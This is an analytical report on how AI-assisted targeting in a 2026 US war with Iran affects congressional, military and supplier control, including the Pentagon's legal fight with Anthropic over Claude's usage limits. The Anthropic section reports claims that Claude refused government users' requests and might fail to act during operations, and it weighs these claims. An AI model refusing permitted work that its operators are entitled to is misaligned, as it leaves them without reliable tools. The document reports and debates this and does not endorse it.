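General Caine described months and in some cases years of planning for the attack on Iran, so the decision was not hurried, though the final order may have been quick. In the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Caine said the opening strike followed a "trigger event" that Israeli forces conducted with the help of American intelligence. But Congress could have debated the war during the months of planning. It authorised force against Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion, so a vote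 need not reveal the date of an attack.

President Trump did not ask Congress to vote before the bombing of Iran began. According to *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* (Manes, 2026), he notified Congress on 2 March, two days after the bombing started, and his report does not address why he acted without prior authorisation. His defenders could say that a public debate would have sent Iran's leaders into hiding, which is a good reason to keep the date and targets secret but a weaker one for never asking Congress whether to go to war. That argument also does not depend on fast targeting, since it would still apply if the air force took a week to find each target.

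In 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government normally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces into an armed operation abroad. A 2005 law requires the government to state in its request the mission's aim, area, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. If danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must seek approval without delay and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

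Very short operations can still avoid a parliamentary vote. In February 2011 German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya, and the mission ended before the Bundestag could consider it. The Constitutional Court held in 2015 that the government did not have to seek approval for an operation that was already over, but did have to inform parliament promptly. A government that had planned an air campaign for months would find it much harder to cite imminent danger as a reason for acting without prior approval.

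The German rule requiring parliamentary approval gives less control than it might seem to. The governing parties usually have a majority in the Bundestag, which has approved nearly every request. The Bundestag also votes on missions rather than individual targets, so once it has approved a mission, it has no more time than Congress does to examine a particular target.

### Forty-eight hours and sixty days

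The American rule is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end the operation within 60 days of that report unless Congress has declared war or authorised the operation. OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) adds that the president can take another 30 days to withdraw forces safely.

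Because Trump reported on 2 March, the 60 days ended on 1 May. The American target count rose much faster than Congress acted. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported Admiral Cooper's figure for the day of the first Senate vote, and CENTCOM supplied the later totals.

| Date | What happened | American targets struck so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The war was 24 hours old | Over 1,000 |
| 2 March | Trump reported to Congress | Between 1,000 and 2,000 |
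| 4 March | The Senate held its first vote | Nearly 2,000 |
| 28 March | The war was four weeks old | Over 11,000 |
| 7 April | Trump ordered a ceasefire | Over 13,000 |
| 1 May | The 60 days ran out | Over 13,000 |

Faster targeting lets a president hit many more targets within the 60-day limit on military action that Congress has not authorised. At the American rate in Yemen in 2025, just under 20 targets a day, 60 days of bombing would hit about 1,200 targets. At the average rate in Iran, 340 a day, it would hit about 20,400.

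A faster campaign may also finish before the deadline. American forces needed to strike about 210 targets a day to hit 13,000 between 28 February and 1 May. They could probably have done this without AI, because the same force could have struck an estimated 240 a day without it. At that rate, the bombing would have taken 54 days and ended in late April.

The War Powers Resolution gives Congress a fast procedure for directing withdrawal. A committee has 15 days to report a measure and the full chamber has three more days to vote, after which the other chamber gets the same 18 days (Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). If each chamber uses all its time, the process takes 36 days, almost as long as the 38 days of bombing. Reconciling the two versions, if they differ, can add another 12. Both chambers can move faster, and in March each voted within a week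 of the first strikes.

### What counts as hostilities

The 60-day rule should favour the legislature, because the war has to end if Congress does nothing. On 1 May, however, the president declared that the rule no longer applied, writing to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated" (Trump, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth had told a hearing the day before that a ceasefire pauses or stops the 60-day clock. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Congress did not try to enforce the deadline and left for a week's recess.

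Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejects the president's reasoning. The US Navy was still blockading Iran, an act of war, and on 19 April a destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. The committee that drafted the 1973 law chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. But Congress left that definition out of the law, and since 1975 the executive has used a narrower one that requires units to be exchanging fire.

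Presidents also got around the clock in earlier campaigns. During clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each incident separately, so each one started a new clock. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its part in bombing Libya no longer amounted to hostilities, partly because no American ground troops were at risk. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs, saying that drones carried out the strikes from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. These campaigns were far slower than the one in Iran. In 2011 and 2025 the technology helped the executive by keeping Americans out of danger, and the speed of targeting had little to do with it.

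Speed could still strengthen the executive's legal case. According to Anderson, the executive branch claims that a president may use force without legislative approval if it serves important national interests and its nature, scope and duration fall short of "war", meaning prolonged and substantial fighting that typically exposes American troops to significant risk over a long period. Hitting 6,000 targets in 20 days does similar damage to hitting them in 300, but the shorter campaign looks less like a war under this test. A legislature that wanted to prevent speed from weakening its control could add a limit on the number of strikes to the limit on days.

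### Congress votes on the war

By late November Congress had held 21 votes on ending the war, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. The table lists 11 of them.

| Date (2026) | Chamber | For limiting the war | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 |
| 15 April | Senate | 47 | 52 |
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 |
| 19 May | Senate | 50 | 47 |
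| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

The May vote only moved a measure out of committee. In June, the Senate gave final approval to a resolution that the House had already passed. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that this was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law. The war continued, and the White House said the resolution had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

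The White House could dismiss the resolution because of *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that Congress can impose new legal duties only through measures that go to the president for signature or veto. The 1973 law lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. Most lawyers think the ruling makes this provision unconstitutional, though no court has decided the question. Congress can pass a joint resolution instead, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A president who starts a war without Congress's approval can therefore continue it with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

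Anderson thinks the June resolution may still carry some legal weight. The executive justifies acting alone partly by arguing that Congress has long accepted such uses of force, and a formal vote against this war is evidence that Congress has not accepted it. Some judges have also suggested that they would be more willing to hear a war powers case if Congress and the executive had reached an open impasse.

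Congress needed time to build a majority. Its first successful vote came 80 days after the war began and six weeks after the bombing ended. Anderson attributes the change in votes to the war's growing unpopularity, the missed deadline and the defeat of several Republican legislators by Trump-backed challengers. This delay is the best argument that speed matters to political control. If the bombing had produced a settlement in April, the war would have ended before legislators had the chance to change their minds and affect it.

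### Rules for military AI

Legislators may be unable to examine targets, but they can write rules for the software that proposes them. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons, not this software. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 version on 5 June. The Pentagon had 90 days, so its deadline was 3 September. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the executive can loosen it without asking Congress.

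Congress puts most of its rules in the defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Besides the reporting duties on autonomous weapons, the act for 2025 declares that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for reviewing a target that software recommends.

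Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026), it would stop the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to spy on Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill's text, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, is looser than the announcement. It forbids autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to the directive's wording and so probably would not require manual control either. The bill would put the Pentagon's policy into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it on its own, but it would probably change little about how a strike happens.

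In June, Slotkin told NOTUS that her text had entered the first draft of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, which she took as a sign of bipartisan support (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they still had to survive negotiations with the House. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong guardrails in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

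Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a broader bill on 2 June. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), it would ban the use of AI to target or launch nuclear weapons and would also ban the development of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The bill would create a framework for the Pentagon's operational use of AI, which could cover a program like Maven.

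| Rule | Autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Not covered | In force, under revision from June 2026 |
| Reporting provisions in recent acts | Covered | Not covered | Law |
| AI Guardrails Act | Covered | Nuclear launch only | In the Senate's draft defence bill, June 2026 |
| Kelly's provision | Covered | Probably covered, if a human keeps final authority | Added to the Senate's defence bill, June 2026 |
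| Gillibrand's bill | Offensive weapons covered | Covered in part | Introduced June 2026 |

An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target might comply with every rule in the table. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls it misleading to suggest that the legislation will prohibit the military's use of AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit the Senate with trying to restrict how the Pentagon uses AI but find that important gaps remain in civilian protection. A stronger rule for Maven might require a recent image of every building, a named person who has checked it and a record of the check.

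### Reviewing strikes afterwards

A court or committee that examines a strike afterwards can take a year and still punish an officer, compensate a family or change the rules for the next campaign. Its problem is the number of cases. Suppose that 1% of targets lead to a credible report of civilian harm, and that ten investigators each need 20 working days per report. A campaign against 1,000 targets would produce ten cases, which they could finish in 20 working days. A campaign against 13,000 targets would produce 130 cases and take them 260 working days, about a year. The investigators could use AI to collect evidence, but they would still have to find and interview witnesses.

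The Pentagon reduced its capacity for reviews before the war. In addition to the cuts to civilian-harm specialists, Hegseth ordered in May 2025 that the office overseeing realistic testing of new weapons shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. Congress had created that office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. With fewer testers, more faults will first appear in combat, and investigators will have to find them there.

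Reviewers also need to know what the software did. The Pentagon could not establish this for the 2024 strikes in Iraq that Hehir mentions. Without that information, a legislature cannot compare strikes with and without AI, and a court cannot decide whether an officer relied on the software's recommendation. Even in a fast campaign, software can automatically log when a target first appeared, which images an officer opened and how long the officer looked at them. If someone requires these logs and lets outsiders read them, a fast digital process could leave better evidence than printouts and telephone calls did.

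Anisha Mohammed argues in the Oxford Political Review that legislators, courts and the public find targeting harder to assess as it becomes more technical and classified. Extra time would not solve this problem because they lack access to the information, as with the withheld report on the Minab school strike.

American judges usually stay out of war powers disputes. According to Anderson, they tend to find that a dispute is not ready for a court or is a political question for the other two branches. They have done so for decades, including in wars that lasted long enough for a full trial.

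### Law, secrecy and party politics

Executives may have gained control over war for reasons that have little to do with speed. The president may prevail over Congress because the law lets him act first, he decides what legislators know, and his party supports him. If this explanation is right, Congress should have little control in slow campaigns as well as fast ones, and extra time should help it only when party loyalties change.

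The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Presidents stretched the 60-day rule in the 1980s and in 2011, long before Maven. In the Iran war, Congress had nine months to act. The March vote in the House ran largely along party lines, and Rand Paul was the only Republican to support the Senate measure that week, according to KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). Members had received classified briefings, so they had some information when they voted. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) doubts another common explanation, that legislators avoid such votes to escape responsibility, because nearly half of them had just voted to make Trump seek authorisation.

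Politics influenced individual senators' votes more than the pace of the fighting did. The day after the June resolution passed, Trump confronted Republican senators at a lunch, and a separate effort to limit his powers failed when some of them changed sides, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Senator Bill Cassidy, who had lost his primary to a Trump-backed opponent, supported the June measure but opposed the later ones. Senator Thom Tillis backed the September resolution but voted against the one in November, telling CBS News that it would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress". He objected to the measure's legal weakness, which another month of debate would not have changed.

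Speed also left Congress with less of the bombing to stop. The president did far more damage before Congress first voted than he could have in a slower campaign, and the main bombing ended before the deadline. But when Trump resumed strikes in July, legislators had been debating the war for four months and still could not make him stop. The House voted against the war again on 23 July, but the Senate blocked a similar measure within hours, as Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* reported.

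Congress may have more success using its control over funding, because a president needs new money to keep fighting for long. During Trump's first term, a coalition against American involvement in Yemen's war failed to override his veto but later put some limits into defence bills that he needed to sign. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Democrats were considering a similar approach to the stopgap funding bill due by 11 December. From January, when the war will be in its eleventh month, they will hold 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, 11 and 32 short of the numbers needed to override a veto. If they use the budget to stop the war, Congress will have regained some control while still acting more slowly than the president.

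## The power of companies that supply the systems

While Congress debated the Iran war, the Pentagon was in court against Anthropic, the American AI developer whose language model, Claude, it had used in the campaign. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to remove the company from defence work. The dispute tests the premise that those who hold the technology gain control, because each side accused the other of claiming too much control.

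### Owning, operating, changing and switching off

Different parties often hold different powers over a military system. The owner sets the terms of sale, and the operator decides which problems to use the system on. Anyone able to change the system can alter thousands of later recommendations at once, and anyone able to switch it off can stop an operation halfway through.

| System | Owner | Operator | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
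|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on military networks | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic, by training a new model that the Pentagon must accept | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Maven Smart System | Palantir owns the platform | US forces | Palantir writes the software, and US forces choose many settings | US forces; Palantir's ability is not public |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX | SpaceX runs the satellites, and Ukrainian units use the terminals | SpaceX | SpaceX |

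The Pentagon did not rebut the evidence behind the entries for Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic has delivered a model for military networks, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type into it. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

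The harm a supplier can do by leaving depends on how long its product keeps working. If a force needs *S* months to find and install a replacement, and the old product works for *N* months after the supplier withdraws, the force goes without for

S − N months,

or not at all if *N* is larger. A force that needs seven months to replace a satellite network has seven months without one if the owner cuts it off today. With a stored model that still works a year later, it has no gap, although the model will be out of date.

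### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

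That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

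A military operation then added to the distrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), relying on press reports that Anthropic gave the court, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the negotiations, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to another contractor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

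On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply goods for national defence. The second threat implied that Claude was essential, even though the first implied that it was a danger to national security.

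Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that his order to contractors had no basis in statute. Claude was still part of Maven when the bombing of Iran began on 28 February.

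Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its official notice the same day, and five days later it sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two results

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April, the day after Trump ordered the ceasefire, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The court, as quoted by MeriTalk, weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict".

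Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
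|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

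Lin concluded that § 3252 covers hidden hostile acts, such as planting malicious code. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition because openly stating contract terms and refusing to change them is not such an act.

Katsas relied on the broader wording of § 4713, reading "manipulate" to include controlling how a product works, even with good motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view the company manipulates what Claude does. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the majority accepted that the company may have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

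Anthropic had argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole definition in § 4713 requires a bad motive. Henderson agreed that the law requires malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions of the law point to a narrower purpose. The majority's reading is supported by the fact that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other, and presumably meant something by the change. But the same reading could make almost any company that builds limits into its software a security risk.

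The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, so the wording does not explain everything. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited public attacks by Trump and Hegseth and a Pentagon memo that partly blamed the increased risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The courts were judging different measures, and Lin's included the attempted boycott by contractors, which looks more like punishment than a purchasing decision does. Still, Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it is hard to see how one could be retaliation and the other not.

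Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard its reply before acting. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon had not followed the law's advance procedures, but the court treated this as harmless error.

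Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The government had to win only one of the two cases to put contractors at risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

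### Whether Anthropic wanted a veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders must be able to rely on their tools. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system built on Claude might fail to engage when it should, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Soldiers could die if a model refused an order during an attack. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. In one case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

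In March Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a new version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests new models and decides when to install them. But testing can miss things, and at the hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her concern is reasonable, but the government conceded in California that it applies to every large language model, so a supplier that accepts all lawful uses can also deliver an unpredictable one.

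Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He described this as an approval role in operations. If such a call took an hour and a commander had ten minutes, the company could decide the outcome by answering slowly. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy, which it had no technical means to enforce on military networks.

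The Pentagon also argues on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic replies that it declined to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also argues that a developer knows where its own model fails. Henderson objected to the majority's ruling because it leaves a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that other American companies could face the same punishment, according to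 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

Anthropic has the better argument about what it could do once Claude was on military networks. The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a supplier whose limits might affect later models, but it could have done so by ending the contract. Neither side's preferred rule gives Congress much control. Under Anthropic's terms, company executives set the two limits. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, the executive branch decides how to use the software wherever Congress has not made a rule, and Congress was still debating its rules on autonomous weapons.

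### Google and Project Maven

In spring 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the "business of war", and some resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would finish its Project Maven contract but not renew it when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protest changed what Google did, but Maven continued. The Pentagon had months of notice, and other companies, including Palantir, wanted the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and that December its Gemini models were the first available on GenAI.mil.

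The power in this case came partly from the employees, whose skills Google could not easily replace. A supplier may therefore contain groups with different aims. Its chief executive may want a military contract that its engineers refuse to work on, or its investors may want the contract more than the chief executive does.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine began using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it for communications and for controlling drones. SpaceX was in a stronger position than Anthropic because it ran the satellites and could decide where the terminals worked.

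In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones lost their Starlink connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk said that coverage had not been active there, and that he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation. Isaacson then accepted that he had misunderstood, so the best-supported version is that Musk refused to extend the service.

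A separate incident is still in dispute. In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went offline, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops faltered. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong. In February 2023, however, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

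Under either account of the Crimea attack, Musk had control in the full sense, because he understood what Ukraine wanted to do, had time to decide and changed the outcome on purpose. No Ukrainian voter or minister could overrule him. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine. Such a contract gives a government some influence over the service, but the government still lacks another satellite network.

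### Dependence on Palantir

Palantir has not refused the Pentagon anything comparable, and its leaders strongly support military work. Its power comes from being hard to replace. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, an established program with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. That status gives users more reason to build their work around Maven and makes it harder for a later official to cancel.

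The Pentagon has described dependence on a single supplier as being "single-threaded on one vendor." It can reduce that dependence at one level of a system while increasing it at another. Claude was part of Maven, so the Pentagon could replace it without giving every planner a new interface. The Pentagon can now choose among language models, but its staff still reach them through Palantir's platform.

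Replacing the platform would probably take longer. If each of Maven's 100,000 or more users needed 20 hours of training on a new system, the training would take at least two million hours in total, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Engineers would also have to reconnect all the data sources and test the results.

High switching costs let a supplier charge more. Suppose a rival platform costs $500 million over five years and moving to it costs another $300 million. Palantir can then charge up to $800 million over those five years before the Pentagon would save money by leaving. The government could lower the cost of switching by owning its data outright and requiring standard connections that other companies' software can use. It could also pay a second company every year to keep a smaller alternative running, which would make a threat to leave believable.

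A supplier can also influence decisions without any dispute. Palantir's engineers choose how Maven displays options and which warnings appear, as when they added checks on old intelligence after the Minab strike. These choices affect thousands of targets, but they don't give the engineers full control over any one of them, since the engineers usually don't know which building an officer is looking at.

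### Allies that rely on an American system

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the command that runs its operations. Sharing a system helps allied staffs exchange targets and plans. It also makes European members depend on Palantir and on the US government, which has legal authority over American companies and supplies much of the intelligence that makes the software useful.

An ally can lose access to a system even when its supplier is willing to keep providing it. In March 2025, the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to press Kyiv over peace talks. Washington also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme, and Maxar, which supplied the images, carried out that decision.

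The White House's June order against off switches protects American forces from their suppliers. An ally would need similar promises from both the company and Washington, and a contract with Palantir cannot bind a future president. Allies could protect themselves better by keeping the software and essential data on their own computers, with staff who can run them without outside help, though this would not replace American satellites.

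### Refusing, replacing and compelling

A supplier's refusal is most likely to stop the government when no other company can do the job. Suppose each capable company has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use and decides independently. The government then has a 50% chance of finding no supplier if there is one company, but only about a 6% chance if there are four. If the government punishes one company and fear lowers each company's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all four refuse falls to 0.16%.

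Anthropic was in roughly this position. Hegseth told its leaders that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the ban. Anthropic prevented two uses of its product, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's product.

The state had more ways to apply pressure, since it could exclude Anthropic from military work, warn off its customers and threaten to compel it. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its $200 million agreement was worth, and over 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so compulsion remains untested. The government might be able to force a company to hand over an existing model, but training a new one without restrictions would require skilled people to do work they object to.

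The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and the main bombing of Iran lasted 38 days. The Pentagon therefore had Claude available for the whole campaign, even though it had just called Anthropic, the supplier, a security risk. Anthropic could not switch Claude off the way SpaceX can switch off Starlink, so it could not have withdrawn Claude on the first night. That limit protected the Pentagon more than the Pentagon's power to punish the company did.

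These cases give limited support to the premise that faster targeting weakens military and political control. SpaceX had real control over some Ukrainian operations because it ran a network that Ukraine could not replace, not because faster targeting had shut out ministers. Anthropic's influence came from months of negotiation and had little to do with how quickly officers approved strikes. When an officer has too little time to check a target, neither company necessarily gains the power to decide whether it is struck.

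Speed can still increase a supplier's power over time, because armed forces reorganise around the software. If 20 people with Maven really can match a targeting cell of 2,000, a headquarters that reassigns the other 1,980 has only 1% of its old targeting staff when the software stops. It would therefore find it harder to refuse a price increase or a new condition from its supplier. Keeping enough trained staff to work without Maven for a few months would reduce that pressure but give up some of the savings that made the system attractive.

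## Crises in which both sides use fast automated systems

Iran had no known targeting system comparable to Maven, but in a crisis between the United States and China, both sides would have fast sensors, long-range missiles and software that proposes targets. Each might act faster to protect itself, and both might then have less control over whether the crisis becomes a war.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

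Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, analysed this danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined taking a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

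Schelling put numbers on the choice. Applied to two countries that must each decide whether to wait or attack, they look like this:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A knows that B will wait, it gets 1 by waiting and only 0.5 by attacking. If A knows that B will attack, it gets −0.5 by waiting and 0 by attacking too. A would therefore attack only because it expects B to. If *p* is the chance that B attacks, A can expect

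1 − 1.5*p* from waiting, and 0.5 − 0.5*p* from attacking,

so waiting is better until *p* reaches 50%.

Schelling found that small fears do not build on each other until they cause a war if both governments calculate coolly and know each other's chance of error. Suppose each has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or out of madness. Waiting is then worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Both governments can see this, so neither needs to fear that the other will attack out of fear. If one government's chance of error rises to 60%, the other does better by attacking. The first government can see that, so it also attacks, and the two go to war although both would have preferred peace.

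### Shorter warning times

In Schelling's model, fear can build up when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. These systems may miss a real attack or register a seagull as an enemy aircraft. A frightened government will usually accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to strike by mistake and gives its opponent more reason to be frightened.

Invented figures show how this can grow. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus a fraction *k* of the other side's chance. If *k* is the same for both, each side's chance settles at

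*p* = 5% / (1 − *k*).

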